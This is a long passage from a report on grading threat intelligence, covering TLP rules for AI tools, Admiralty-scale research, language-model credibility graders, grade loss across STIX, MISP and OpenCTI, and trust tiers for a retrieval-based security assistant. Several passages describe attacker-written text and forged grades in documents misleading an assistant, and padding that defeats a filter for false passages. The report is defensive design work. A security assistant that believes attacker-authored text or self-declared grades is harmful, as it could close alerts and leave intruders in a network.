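The clearest rule that names both TLP and AI comes from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Its April 2026 policy forbids staff and contractors from putting information marked AMBER, AMBER+STRICT or RED into AI tools (ENISA, 2026). But the policy lets the European Commission's internally hosted models process sensitive information, so in effect it bans outside models. The rule applies to work for ENISA and does not bind other recipients of a marked report.

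Other agencies give general advice about sensitive data. CERT-EU's *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2025), from the response team for EU institutions, advises organisations to assume that anything they give to free public AI services could become public. It suggests locally hosted models, or commercial services whose contracts keep data in a chosen region and out of training. The Irish NCSC's *Cybersecurity Guidance on Generative AI for PSBs* is stricter about the public services. It tells public bodies never to give these services data they want to keep out of the public domain, including details of their networks and software.

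This advice also affects GREEN reports. CISA lets recipients share GREEN information with their service providers, which seems to include a model provider under contract. But FIRST excludes publicly accessible channels, and under CERT-EU's assumption a free chatbot may be one. RED reports are harder to use with AI, because even a model on the company's own servers may leave copies in logs that administrators can read.

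Senders could remove much of the uncertainty. CISA offers sample wording that allows a recipient to share a report with its cybersecurity providers, provided they do not use it for other clients. A sender could add a similar line allowing recipients to use the report with hosted models whose providers neither train on the text nor keep it.

Without clear rules, even specialists can mishandle sensitive information. ITPro reported that CISA's interim chief uploaded sensitive documents to a public version of ChatGPT. According to ClearanceJobs, the agency's security controls flagged the contracting information, and an internal review followed.

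### A test for colour confusion in models

No published experiment appears to have tested whether language models treat a TLP colour as a sign of reliability. Mahapatra measured what models sent out, not what they accepted as true, and used plain-English headers instead of TLP colours.

A researcher could easily adapt the method by writing pairs of short reports that contradict each other. Report A would describe an address as attacker infrastructure, and report B would describe it as a legitimate service. Both would have the same Admiralty grade, such as C3. In half the trials A would be marked RED and B CLEAR, and in the other half the colours would be swapped. The researcher would keep everything else the same and ask the model to choose the more credible report.

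If the colours have no effect, the model should choose A equally often in both halves. If it chooses A in 60% of trials when A is RED and in 45% when A is CLEAR, the 15-percentage-point difference comes from the colours. A difference in the other direction would mean the model gives more weight to public reports. Reversing which report calls the address dangerous would show whether the model treats RED as a warning about the address.

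The two reports would need to be about equally convincing. If the model almost always chose A whatever its colour, the test could not reveal an effect, which was also the problem with Mahapatra's confidential header. Some trials should keep the colours fixed and change a grade, to check whether the model responds to labels at all. The researcher would also need many different pairs of reports, because repeated runs on one pair mostly show how the model handles that pair.

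If models do confuse a passage's colour with its reliability, there is a simple fix. The software can use the colour to decide who may see the passage, remove the colour from the text before the model reads it, and add the correct marking to the finished answer.

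## How consistently do people and models assign grades?

Recipients only have to follow the Traffic Light colour that the sender chose. An Admiralty grade is a judgement, so two people can grade the same report differently. In the 1960s, US Army researchers began to study how officers graded reports in practice.

### Agreement between human graders

Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) collected 695 pairs of ratings that intelligence staff gave to reports during US Army field exercises. Icard reports that the letter and the number held the same position on their scales (A with 1, B with 2 and so on) in 608 pairs, or 87%. B2 alone accounted for 518. More than half of the 36 possible grades never appeared, including A5 and E1, the two that best show why the scale has a separate letter and number. Samet (1975) reports in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating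 Military Intelligence* that fewer than half of the reports in the exercises had any rating.

If three-quarters of graded reports are rated B2, the grade does little to help a reader choose among them. Most of those reports may have deserved a B2, but the counts don't show what the right grades were. Irwin and Mandel, who reviewed the research on the scale in 2019, suggested that graders also see B2 as a safe choice because it marks a report as valuable without sounding overconfident or uncritical.

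In a follow-up study that Samet summarises, Baker and Mace compared grades given by officers on an intelligence course with the school's answers. The officers chose a different letter about 15% of the time and a different number 49% of the time. The number may be harder to assign because the grader has to know what else has been reported on the subject. Baker and Mace also tried a flow diagram that led officers to a grade through simple questions, but the officers' ratings did not improve.

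### How readers combine the letter and the number

Samet tested 37 army captains who were finishing an intelligence course, in two sessions two weeks apart. Samet excluded 12 others whose answers were incoherent, so the 37 were probably fairly careful graders.

In one task, the captains saw only a report's letter and estimated the chance that it also carried each number. Under the doctrine of separate ratings, the letter should not affect these estimates, and ten captains answered accordingly. On average, the other 27 thought 2 was the most likely number for a B source and 3 for a C source, though they also gave the neighbouring numbers a good chance. At the end, 24 of the 37 said they could not truly make the two judgements independently.

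Samet thought this reasonable, because a source's record is the best guide to a report's truth when nothing else is known. But it can lead the reader to count the same evidence twice. If a grader gives the response team's advisory in the workstation case a 2 only because the team has a B, a reader who sees B2 will assume that the claim also fits other information, though nobody has checked.

The captains also imagined receiving a report that the enemy would attack their camp the next day. For each of the 25 grades that don't include F or 6, they estimated the chance that the attack would happen. These are some of the averages.

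| Number | Source graded A | Source graded C | Source graded E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 87% | 75% |
| 3 | 74% | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 38% | 25% | 14% |

Estimates for mismatched grades fell in between, but closer to the estimate for the number alone. Captains put the chance at 18% for an E with no number, 93% for a 1 with no letter, and 75% for E1. Overall, one step down in the number lowered the estimate about as much as two steps down in the letter. When the captains had to choose between a report with the better letter and one with the better number, they chose the one with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second.

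The captains largely agreed on how to rank the grades. The average correlation between two captains' rankings was 0.89, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But they disagreed about what each grade meant, and the percentages they assigned to both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true" ranged from 40% to 80%. E1 had the widest spread of any combined grade.

Individual captains were not always consistent either. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), a team that includes Mandel, describe how Samet's two tasks can be compared. A captain might choose an A3 report over a C1 report in the first task and then give C1 the higher probability in the second. In a third of cases, the captains either reversed their ranking like this or gave the two grades equal probabilities.

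Kelly and colleagues also ran experiments with 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and then with 175 members of the public. Participants saw a grade without a report and rated, from 0 to 100, how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with that grade would be, and how likely they would be to use it. A better letter and a better number both raised the ratings.

Results for mismatched grades were less clear than in Samet's study. The analysts rated E1 as more likely to be accurate than A5, which fits Samet's result, but the effect was small and did not appear for milder mismatches such as A3 against C1. The public showed no clear preference on accuracy. When asked about trustworthiness, both groups rated A5 above E1, so the order of two mismatched grades can depend on whether people are judging accuracy or trustworthiness. Kelly and colleagues suggest that the number may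 have mattered more to Samet's captains because they had an imagined attack to consider.

It is also unclear whether mismatched grades make people less consistent. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues reported in 2023 that people who rated the same grade twice gave more similar answers when the letter and number matched. Kelly and colleagues suspected that this result came from the scoring method, which tended to record smaller errors for answers near the ends of the scale, where A1 and E5 usually fall. When they used a different method, partial mismatches such as A3 had the smallest errors in both of their new experiments and in their reanalysis of the 2023 data.

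### Do grades predict truth, and should the scale change?

None of these results compares grades with what later turned out to be true. The captains' percentages are beliefs about grades, and the 49% figure measures disagreement with a school's answers.

A security team could run the missing test on its own files by collecting every report it had graded 2 that later proved true or false. Samet's captains read a 2 as a 79% chance of being true, so if only 60 of 100 such reports proved true, the team's readers would be relying on them too much. The sample would be skewed, though, because teams are more likely to follow up alarming claims than dull ones.

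Samet proposed replacing the two ratings with one number, the probability that the report is true, based on everything known, including the source's record. Armies would still keep each source's record, to manage their sources and to estimate that probability when they had no other information. Of the 37 captains, 21 favoured a single scale. NATO analysts had already argued that numbers would work across languages and suit automated systems. Samet warned that it might be hard to train raters well enough that 70% of the reports they rated at 70% turned out to be true.

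Mandel and Irwin have suggested that several people could grade each report and combine their judgements. Averaging would cancel some of the random differences between graders, but not a habit they all share, such as favouring B2.

Defenders of the scale say critics expect too much precision from it. *Source Reliability* describes the notation as "not mathematical" and calls it a review prompt. On this view, a grade succeeds if it makes an analyst stop and think about the source. An explainer from the security-training organisation SANS adds that the scale let early users compare reports of the same observation that arrived weeks or months apart. More than four in five of Samet's captains also blamed the scale's problems on officers who misused it, though Samet attributed this to the captains' having trained under the existing system.

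The captains' rankings may be the best evidence for the defenders. Readers who agree that B2 is better than C3 can use grades to decide what to read first, even if they attach different percentages to them. But agreement on the order doesn't justify software that converts a B2 into a fixed probability.

### Models that rate sources

A language model could at least grade every report that came in, which the staff in the field exercise did not do.

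The largest test of models on a task similar to assigning the letter grade comes from journalism. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) gave three models text from the home pages of 2,302 news outlets, asked whether each outlet was reliable, and compared the answers with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites. The models identified 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets, but GPT-4o mini also labelled a third of the reliable ones unreliable.

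A second rating service, Media Bias/Fact Check, has a middle category. GPT-4o mini called 75% of the outlets in it unreliable, Llama 3.1 called 66% unreliable, and Gemini 1.5 Flash split them about evenly. The models could answer only "reliable" or "unreliable", so neither answer was correct for these outlets, but the percentages show that each model set a different threshold. All three were also more likely to misjudge reliable outlets that leaned right.

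The models explained their favourable ratings with terms such as "neutral language" and "transparency", and their unfavourable ones with terms such as "sensationalism". These explanations may not reflect what produced the ratings. If style did drive the ratings, that would be a serious weakness in threat intelligence, where an attacker can write in a neutral tone. An Admiralty letter is supposed to rest on the source's past reports, and a home page contains little evidence of those. Chandrasekaran, Zaroukian and colleagues, in a US Army Research Laboratory report, note that little is known about how well models detect changes in a source's credibility over time. An assistant would need that ability to notice that someone had taken over a trusted feed.

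### Models that judge threat reports

LRCTI (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a system that judges whether threat reports are credible, comes closer to assigning the Admiralty credibility number. It uses GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, to condense a report into a short claim. The software then retrieves related passages from a collection of security blogs, Wikipedia pages and ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The model reads the best evidence and answers "credible", "incredible" or "not enough information", along with its confidence.

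The designers multiply that confidence by 0.7, because models tend to be overconfident, and search again if the result is below 0.5. The search therefore stops only when the model reports confidence of about 71% or more. This makes the system more cautious, but it can't distinguish confident mistakes from confident correct answers, because it lowers both scores by the same proportion. Performance stopped improving after about three searches.

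Tang and colleagues tested LRCTI on 1,000 threat reports, 547 labelled credible and 453 incredible. Its F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1, was 0.909, compared with 0.858 for the best rival system and 0.782 for GPT-3.5-turbo alone. Retrieved evidence clearly helped the model reproduce the labels. But the people who built the data set had assigned those labels by judging the reliability of each report's source and content, so the score measures agreement with other graders more than truth. The labels also merge source reliability and information credibility, which the Admiralty scale rates separately. And since the final verdict is either "credible" or "incredible", the system cannot give a true report about a new threat the equivalent of an Admiralty 6, "truth cannot be judged".

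Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility-Driven Quality Assessment of Multi-source Cyber Threat Intelligence*, rate the source and the content separately. They use a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to assess the content, and a language model with retrieved expert knowledge to assess the source. The system classifies reports as reliable, unreliable or uncertain, with high reported accuracy on real threat data.

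A feedback step then strengthens the scores when the two assessments agree. This may push reports towards the matched grades that the officers in the 1968 exercise favoured. Agreement is good evidence only if the assessments use different information. If both respond to a well-known publisher's name, for example, the system counts that name twice.

*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) contains the strongest warning about models in this work. It tested how well models read reports, which matters for grading because a model that misreads a report will grade a claim the report never made. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 had to extract details such as the attacking group and the software flaws it exploited from 350 real threat reports, averaging about 3,000 words. Without examples to learn from, they missed between 10%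 and 13% of the flaws and about a quarter of the campaigns.

Mezzi and colleagues also call the models inconsistent and overconfident, but their evidence is weaker. They ran the same prompts ten times, and the extraction scores varied by at most 0.02, although individual answers could have changed more and cancelled out in the total. They measured confidence only for GPT-4o. Without examples, the average gap between its stated probabilities and its actual success rate was between 13 and 28 percentage points, depending on the detail extracted. That is a large gap, but the measure doesn't include direction, so it can't show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident. Training GPT-4o further on similar reports widened the gap for most details.

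Those models are several generations old, and current ones handle long documents much better. Newer evidence on models as judges is still mixed. Santa Clara University's *LLM Benchmark Performance Report* (2026) tested 13 leading models from December 2025 on finding and categorising the sources quoted in news articles. On one of the tasks, only two reached 80% accuracy. A grader needs to identify and categorise sources to notice, for instance, that a feed entry comes from a blog.

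*Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) used models to score reports on disasters, including Cyclone Idai. One judge model placed AI-written reports slightly above the best human standard, but within the margin of error. A second judge, Luna, did not reproduce that order. The original set-up also cut off every report after 20,000 characters, which shortened 56 of the 100 professional reports from the main disasters. This affected scores more than the difference between the AI and human reports did. A report's grade could therefore change with the judge or the length limit.

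### The circularity of grading reports by other reports

The Admiralty number requires comparing a claim with other information, so LRCTI's basic method is sound. But the other information also consists of reports, which somebody has to grade too.

In the workstation case, suppose a model grades the blog post that calls the address harmless. It retrieves the community feed entry, which agrees, and raises the blog post's credibility from 50% to 75%. It then grades the feed entry, retrieves the blog post and raises the entry to 75% too. If the system stores those scores and repeats the process the next day, both could rise to 87.5%, even though the feed entry was a copy and nobody has learned anything new about the address. An attacker who wrote both texts would get the same result.

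Tang and colleagues removed duplicate reports from their collection, which would catch word-for-word copies but might miss paraphrases. If most of the collection came from one mistaken post, a better grader or a larger collection would not solve the problem.

To break the circle, the system needs evidence that did not come from another publisher. The company could check which program on the workstation contacted the address. If it was the office printer's update program, that would support the blogger's claim. The company could also build each source's record from past cases in which it learned the truth.

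That record can also become circular. Suppose the assistant closes an alert because the feed lists an address as harmless, and the system then counts the closed alert as a correct prediction by the feed. The feed's letter would improve each time the assistant relied on the feed, so the record should include only cases that a person or a direct test has resolved.

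## Where do threat intelligence formats store grades, and where are they lost?

A report's grade has to stay attached to it as it passes between programs. Several programs usually handle the report before a security assistant retrieves it, and each has its own fields for recording quality. STIX, the standard format for exchanging threat data, holds only the number. MISP and OpenCTI, two platforms that security teams use to store and share such data, hold both the letter and the number but treat them differently.

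### STIX has one field for confidence

A file in Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX) consists of objects, which are lists of named fields that software can read. An object may describe an indicator, a report, an organisation or a raw observable, such as an address on its own. The specification, OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025), defines a single field for quality, called "confidence". It holds a whole number from 0 to 100 for how confident the object's creator is that the data are correct.

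The field is optional, and raw observables cannot have it, so a sender who shares only an address has nowhere to put the number.

An appendix converts five other scales into this number. For Admiralty credibility, 1 becomes 90, 2 becomes 70, 3 becomes 50, 4 becomes 30 and 5 becomes 10. In the other direction, each grade covers a range, so 80 to 100 becomes a 1 and 60 to 79 becomes a 2. Software that displays the number on one of these scales must use these conversions.

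An Admiralty rating of 6, "truth cannot be judged", has no numeric equivalent, so the creator leaves the field out. The recipient then cannot tell whether an analyst examined the report and could not judge it, or nobody examined it.

STIX has no field for the Admiralty source letter and no conversion for it. An object can link to a record of its creator, but that link is optional and identifies the creator without rating its reliability. The creator may also be passing on someone else's claim. A sender could write the letter into a free-text label or a custom field, but OASIS allows recipients to ignore both, and to reject content with custom fields they do not understand.

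In a 2016 discussion about the design of STIX, Dave Cridland objected that an Admiralty code could not be reduced to a single confidence score. Keirstead (2016), an IBM product architect, agreed that STIX would need other measures too, but wanted to deal with them one at a time. Another participant on the OASIS mailing list that year pointed out that two recipients may trust the same source to different degrees, and that someone who re-shares data may not know enough to grade it. That is a fair reason for recipients to assign their own letters, but if a recipient gets the data third-hand and doesn't know the original source, the sender's letter might be the only evidence of the source's reliability.

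The confidence field also records the creator's own judgment. If the response team in the workstation case gives its advisory a 90, the team is rating its own work. The company's analyst can record a different view in a separate Opinion object, on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", but an assistant that reads only the confidence field will miss it.

The same appendix converts words of probability, including the US directive's likelihood terms, into this confidence number, so the same field can hold either likelihood or confidence. An analyst who thinks the workstation is probably infected, but has low confidence in that judgement, could enter 70 for "probable" or 15 for "low". The recipient can't tell from the field which one the analyst meant.

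### MISP attaches numbers to tags

MISP users describe quality with tags. A tag has a vocabulary name, a category and usually a value, and the analyst can attach it to a whole event (MISP's record of an incident or report) or to one address within it. For the advisory, the analyst would add these two tags:

`admiralty-scale:source-reliability="b"`
`admiralty-scale:information-credibility="2"`

Dulaunoy and Iklody (2026), in *MISP taxonomy format*, assign a number to each value and recommend that software use it for scoring and filtering. The letters A to E get 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0, as do the numbers 1 to 5. F and 6 both get 50, the same as C and 3. The vocabulary also adds a G for deliberately deceptive sources and gives it 0, the same as E.

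The tag still contains the F, so software loses the information only when it reads the number alone. A filter that admits everything at 50 or above would then treat an unknown blogger like a feed with a mixed record. The 50 has some support, because participants in the experiments Icard describes also placed F and 6 in the middle. But a source with a long, mixed record and a source with no record call for different responses, because a little checking could greatly change the rating of the source with no record.

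During the 2016 discussions, Keirstead asked whether "confidence cannot be evaluated", in another MISP vocabulary, could be −1 instead. The current draft sets it to 50. With −1, a filter that keeps only reports above some threshold would reject those nobody could judge along with the worst ones. Neither number works unless the software has a separate rule for unknowns.

MISP handles likelihood and confidence better than STIX. A guide for its users, *Expressing confidence/estimative probability in an analysis*, recommends the estimative-language vocabulary, which has one set of tags for likelihood and another for confidence in the judgement. The analyst can therefore tag the infection as likely and the confidence as low. The guide argues that such tags let organisations share weak information without troubling recipients who filter it out. The tags can also affect how quickly an indicator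 expires in MISP.

A vocabulary can optionally assign numbers to its words. MISP's vocabulary for open sources uses Sherman Kent's figures, in which "probable" is 75, but it is 70 in the appendix to the STIX specification.

### OpenCTI grades the author and the item separately

OpenCTI's *Reliability and Confidence* describes two fields. Reliability, by default the Admiralty letter, is recorded for an author, which may be an organisation, a person or a system. An analyst can also set it on a report, to rate the original author when the report came through a provider. Confidence is a number from 0 to 100 on each item, such as an indicator or a malware record. The designers merged credibility into confidence because they thought only mature, well-staffed teams would use both ratings.

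Administrators can choose the labels that go with the confidence number. One option is the Admiralty credibility scale. Another is the "Objective" scale, which records whether the source witnessed something, deduced it, induced it or was told it. The Objective scale addresses Icard's complaint that a B2 does not show whether anyone saw the malware contact the address. But each label still stands for a number from 0 to 100, so another platform that receives only the number could display "told" as an Admiralty grade.

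The number also affects which version OpenCTI keeps when two sources describe the same thing. OpenCTI identifies an indicator by its search pattern, so the advisory and the feed entry in the workstation case would become one record if both arrived as indicators for the same address. *Breaking change*, a post by OpenCTI's maker, Filigran, explains that a new version previously replaced the stored one if its confidence was equal or higher. Under that rule, if the advisory had a 70 and the community feed gave all its entries 100, OpenCTI would keep the feed's version.

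Filigran therefore introduced a maximum confidence for every user account, including the accounts that import feeds. An account cannot create an item with confidence above its maximum or change an item whose confidence exceeds it. In Filigran's example, import accounts get 50 by default, junior analysts 70 and lead analysts 100. With a limit of 50, the feed in the workstation case could not overwrite the advisory. The limit works like a source rating, but administrators set it separately and the Admiralty letter does not affect it.

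Missing confidence values can also produce misleading grades. According to OpenCTI's *Deduplication*, if an item has no confidence and a new copy also arrives without one, the item receives the sending account's maximum. Suppose an analyst grades a claim 6 and shares it through STIX, which leaves the field empty. A second copy then arrives, also without a confidence, from an account with a maximum of 80, the level of one of the feeds in Filigran's example. The claim now has a confidence of 80, which the STIX appendix translates as "confirmed by other sources", although nobody has confirmed it.

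Palo Alto Networks, a security company, uses the letter instead in its Cortex products. Its *Indicator verdict* gives the example of an indicator that a C-rated service calls malicious and a D-rated one calls benign, which the product marks as malicious. If the letters are equal, the worse verdict wins. In Cortex, an A4 warning that a server is malicious would therefore beat a D1 report that it is harmless. In OpenCTI, the D1 report would win, provided its account's limit was high enough. Samet's army captains usually preferred the better number, so they would probably have chosen the D1 report too.

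### The same grades in each format

These are the three outside reports from the workstation case, with the grades the analyst gave them on arrival.

| Format | Advisory (B2) | Blog post (F3) | Feed entry (C3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STIX | confidence 70 | confidence 50 | confidence 50 |
| MISP | letter 75, number 75 | letter 50, number 50 | letter 50, number 50 |
| OpenCTI | B on the response team, "probably true" on the indicator | F on the blogger, "possibly true" on the indicator | C on the feed, "possibly true" on the indicator |

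In STIX, the gap between the scores of a government team and an anonymous blogger shrinks to 20 points, and all of it comes from the credibility number. The blog post and the feed entry look the same in STIX, and also in MISP if software uses only the numbers.

Grades can lose more detail when data pass through a second platform. EclecticIQ's threat-intelligence platform stores confidence as none, low, medium or high. According to EclecticIQ's *STIX 2.1 Common Properties*, incoming values from 70 to 100 become high and are exported as 85. Values from 30 to 69 become medium and are exported as 50, and values from 1 to 29 become low and are exported as 15. The platform keeps the original number in an archive field but does not use or export it.

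| Credibility grade | MISP number | STIX confidence | After EclecticIQ | Grade the recipient reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 85 | 1 |
| 2 | 75 | 70 | 85 | 1 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 3 |
| 4 | 25 | 30 | 50 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 6 | 50 | none | none | 6, or never graded |

The advisory's grade rises from "probably true" to "confirmed by other sources", and a doubtful claim's grade rises to "possibly true". Both errors come from converting a five-step scale to a coarser one and back, even though every step complies with the STIX appendix.

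John Wunder, who worked on the standard, described this risk on the OASIS mailing list in 2016. He imagined a user choosing "high" in one tool and a second tool displaying it as an Admiralty 1, and asked whether anyone had confirmed the claim. The final appendix still produces this result, because it converts "high" to 85, which falls within the range for a 1.

Some software replaces the grade. According to MISP's documentation, its export to STIX 1, an older version of the format, sets confidence to "high" for items marked for use in detection software and "none" for all others, whatever their Admiralty tags. An OpenCTI user reported in *Imported sightings' confidence level is always "5* (misje, 2024) that imported sightings, which are records of someone observing a threat, all arrived as "5 - Improbable" regardless of the confidence in the STIX data. This is one user's bug report about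 an old version, but it shows how a software default can be mistaken for an analyst's judgement.

### When the number comes from an algorithm

A confidence number may come from an algorithm rather than an analyst. CISA's *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Scoring Framework Used for Indicator Enrichment* (2021) describes how the agency scores indicators that organisations exchange through its sharing programme. The agency uses the Admiralty credibility scale and deliberately disregards the submitter's reputation. For an indicator that the submitter calls malicious, the algorithm works through four checks and stops at the first match.

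1. If the indicator is on a list of known harmless ones, it scores 10, "improbable".
2. If the scoring organisation has observed it, it scores 90, "confirmed".
3. If an analyst has previously verified it, it scores 70, "probably true".
4. If another source confirms it, it scores 50, "possibly true".

Anything left over scores 30, "doubtfully true".

An indicator confirmed by an independent source gets a 1 on the Admiralty scale, which STIX converts to 90, but CISA's algorithm gives it only 50. The algorithm also has no equivalent of a 6. It gives 30 to an indicator with nothing known about it. An analyst who graded the same indicator 6 would give it 50 in MISP and leave the field empty in STIX. A filter with a minimum score of 40 would accept the MISP version and reject CISA's.

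The second check could mislead the company in the workstation case if it used CISA's method, as CISA invites other organisations to do. The company's logs show that the workstation contacted the address. Read literally, the method counts this as an observation and gives the advisory a score of 90. The blog's claim that the address is harmless scores 10, because the algorithm treats an observed indicator marked benign as improbable. CISA's reason is that people do not usually write detection rules for harmless things. That makes sense for a match from a detection sensor, but ordinary connection logs record every address a computer contacts. If the advisory were wrong and the address belonged to an update service, every company that used the service would appear to confirm the error.

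### How often senders fill in the fields

Published counts of how often feeds fill in these fields are hard to find. CISA warned that not every participant in its programme would supply a confidence score, and Filigran says that imports without confidence scores are one cause of inconsistency in OpenCTI, but neither gives a percentage. In the army exercises, even the intelligence staff left most of their reports ungraded.

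A security team could measure its own feeds in an afternoon by counting, for each feed, the share of objects with a confidence value, the share that name their creator, and the number of different confidence values. The third count matters because a feed that gives all 10,000 of its indicators a confidence of 100 has filled in every confidence field, but the values don't help a reader choose among the indicators.

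### Carrying the letter in STIX

dogesec, which develops threat-intelligence software, proposes a remedy for the missing letter in dogesec's *Representing Admiralty Codes in STIX Without Giving Up Interoperability*. It starts from an OpenCTI export in which the letter sits in a custom field, x_opencti_reliability, that other platforms may not recognise. (The same export gives a credibility of 1 as 100, although the STIX conversion gives 90.) dogesec instead uses marking definitions, the STIX objects that also carry sharing markings such as Traffic Light Protocol colours. One marking holds the letter and another holds the number. Keeping them apart avoids defining 36 combinations and lets users search for all B-rated sources at once.

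Storing the grade in markings would keep a 6 distinct from an empty field. It would also work for raw observables, which can have markings but not a confidence value. But other tools would have to adopt it, and STIX does not require software to support markings. dogesec's rewritten example drops the confidence number, so a recipient whose software ignores the markings would get no grade. Sending both the markings and the number would avoid that. The sender should also identify the grader, because a B that the response team gives itself means less than a B from a company that has used the team's advisories for years.

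### From the platform to the prompt

Suppose the company keeps its reports in OpenCTI, with the advisory correctly graded B2, and copies them into the collection that its assistant searches.

Grades can first be lost at export. Elastic, which makes search and security-monitoring software, offers an OpenCTI connection that imports only indicators. OpenCTI attaches the reliability letter, such as B, to the author or the report, so the letter is lost unless the connection copies it onto each indicator. An administrator can limit the import to chosen authors or confidence levels, but this uses the ratings only to filter the data before export.

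If the data then pass through another platform, the conversions described above may turn the remaining 2 into a 1.

Next, the software splits long documents into chunks, because retrieval works on short passages. A 3,000-word report makes ten chunks of 300 words. If the grade appears only in the report's heading, it ends up in the first chunk. If the address is in the seventh, a question about it will retrieve that chunk without the grade.

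The index, the searchable store of chunks, can also lose the grade. Most indexing software can store metadata with each chunk, such as the date or author, but the designer has to fill in those fields. An importer that reads only an object's description misses the confidence value, which is in a separate field.

Finally, the software assembles the prompt from the question and the retrieved text. A grade in the metadata can affect which passages the software selects, but the model receives the grade only if the software writes it into that text. Otherwise, the model receives a paragraph from the advisory and a paragraph from the blog, with no grade for either.

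The designer can avoid the last three losses by storing both ratings with every chunk and having the software print them beside each passage in the prompt. A line such as "Source reliability B (usually reliable), information credibility 2 (probably true), graded by our analysts on 3 May" takes about 20 words, or 7% of a 300-word chunk. These words are clearer than the number 70 alone, which could mean "probable", "high" or "probably true". The software should take the line from the stored fields and never from the document, since anyone can type a grade into a web page.

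To check the whole route, the team could submit a test report and read the resulting prompt. A report graded E1 would make a better test than a B2, because a program that fills in defaults or derives one rating from the other might get a B2 right by accident, but almost certainly not an E1.

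## How can grades be turned into trust tiers for retrieval?

Once grades appear beside each passage, a designer still has to decide how the assistant may use them. One approach is to sort sources into trust tiers, which are groups of sources whose claims the assistant may use in the same ways.

A security assistant can mention a claim to an analyst, use it to support a conclusion, or act on it, for example by blocking an address or closing an alert. Actions should require the best grades, because an assistant that closes an alert based on a false claim can leave an intruder in the network, while only mentioning the claim does little harm.

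### From grades to permissions

A simple rule could use both halves of the Admiralty grade. A claim goes into an action tier if its source is rated A or B and its credibility is rated 1 or 2. Other claims graded A to C and 1 to 3 go into an evidence tier, where they may support a conclusion that an analyst will read. Everything else goes into a mention tier. Of the 36 possible grades, 4 fall in the action tier, 5 in the evidence tier and 27 in the mention tier.

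Eleven of those 27 contain an F or a 6, so the mention tier includes unknown sources as well as ones known to be unreliable. The assistant should treat them differently. An F3 claim is a reason to look for evidence elsewhere, such as in the company's logs, while an E5 claim usually isn't.

The rule also puts E1 in the mention tier, even though independent sources have confirmed the claim. This does little harm, because the assistant can base its conclusion on the confirming sources, which have their own grades.

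The table applies the rule to an assistant's usual sources, assuming each claim has a credibility of 2. The reliability letters are starting points, and a team should replace them as it builds its own records.

| Source | Usual letter | Tier | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own sensors | A | Action | They show only what they recorded |
| Government advisories | A or B | Action | They may arrive after attacks have begun |
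| Vendor reports | B for malware, C for naming attackers | Action or evidence | The letter depends on the kind of claim |
| Sharing communities | C | Evidence | An entry may be a copy of a worse source |
| Internal wiki | C | Evidence | Pages go out of date, and many people can edit them |
| Blogs | F until the author has a record | Mention | The author may be anyone |
| Social media | F | Mention | Accounts are easy to create or take over |
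| Text from machines an attacker has touched | E | Mention | The attacker may have written it |

Sensor data and attacker-written text can arrive in the same log entry. The company's equipment records the time and destination of a connection, but the entry may also include a file name that the intruder chose. If the file is called "approved_by_IT.exe", the assistant is allowed to report that a file with that name exists, but not to conclude that the IT department approved it.

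In the workstation case, the advisory (B2) belongs in the action tier and the blog post (F3) in the mention tier. The feed entry (C3) would belong in the evidence tier, but it is a copy of the blog post, so it should take the blogger's F rating. The software can make that correction only if someone has recorded where the entry came from.

*Scoring Models*, the published rating rules of one threat-intelligence project, uses a stricter mapping. Only A sources can anchor detection rules. B sources provide context and help form hypotheses, while claims from C sources stay on a watchlist unless something corroborates them. Under those rules, the B-rated advisory could not justify a detection rule by itself. A company that can undo a block in seconds may not need to be so strict.

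### Why one letter per source is too coarse

A vendor with a copy of some malware can run it in a laboratory and watch which servers it contacts. But the vendor has to infer which group used it, often from tools that several groups share. Attribution can also take longer. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 2026*, notes that evidence linking a flaw to ransomware campaigns often appears well after the first report that attackers are exploiting it. So the same vendor might deserve a B for malware analysis and a C for attribution.

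Sources also serve different purposes. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues, 2026) counted how many of 54 confirmed attacks on critical infrastructure and how many of 12 comparison cases the main public sources had covered. The comparison cases were mostly serious flaws with no publicly reported attack within 180 days.

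Research by leading vendors covered 42 of the attacks and 4 of the comparison cases. US-CERT alerts, the US government's warnings of active threats, covered 15 attacks and no comparison cases. The government's ICS-CERT advisories, which describe flaws in industrial equipment, covered only 4 attacks but 8 comparison cases.

Both government series would probably get an A or a B. But an ICS-CERT advisory is strong evidence that a flaw exists and weak evidence that anyone is attacking it. Emeksiz and colleagues likewise attribute the difference to the sources' missions, not their quality. The comparison group has only 12 cases, though, so even a source that covered none of them could have a true coverage rate of up to 22%.

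A designer could give each source a separate letter for each kind of claim, such as what a file does, who owns an address, whether attackers are exploiting a flaw and who those attackers are. With 40 sources and these four kinds of claim, that makes 160 letters, and most teams would have a useful track record for only a few. A more practical design gives each source a default letter and overrides it where the records show a difference. The software would then have to grade claims individually, because one report often contains several kinds.

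### Exclude, rerank, label or limit actions

The simplest use of a tier is to exclude everything below it. CISA lets recipients of its shared indicators filter out those that score below a level they choose. An excluded passage cannot mislead the model, because the model never reads it. But the analyst never learns that the passage existed, and the method depends on a good cut-off.

A cut-off can fail even when the ranking behind it is sound. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) padded false medical passages with shuffled words until they were as long as genuine ones. Their own experimental filter still ranked a false passage as more suspicious than a genuine one about 95% of the time. But at its fixed cut-off, it missed 98.6% of the false passages, though it had missed none before the padding.

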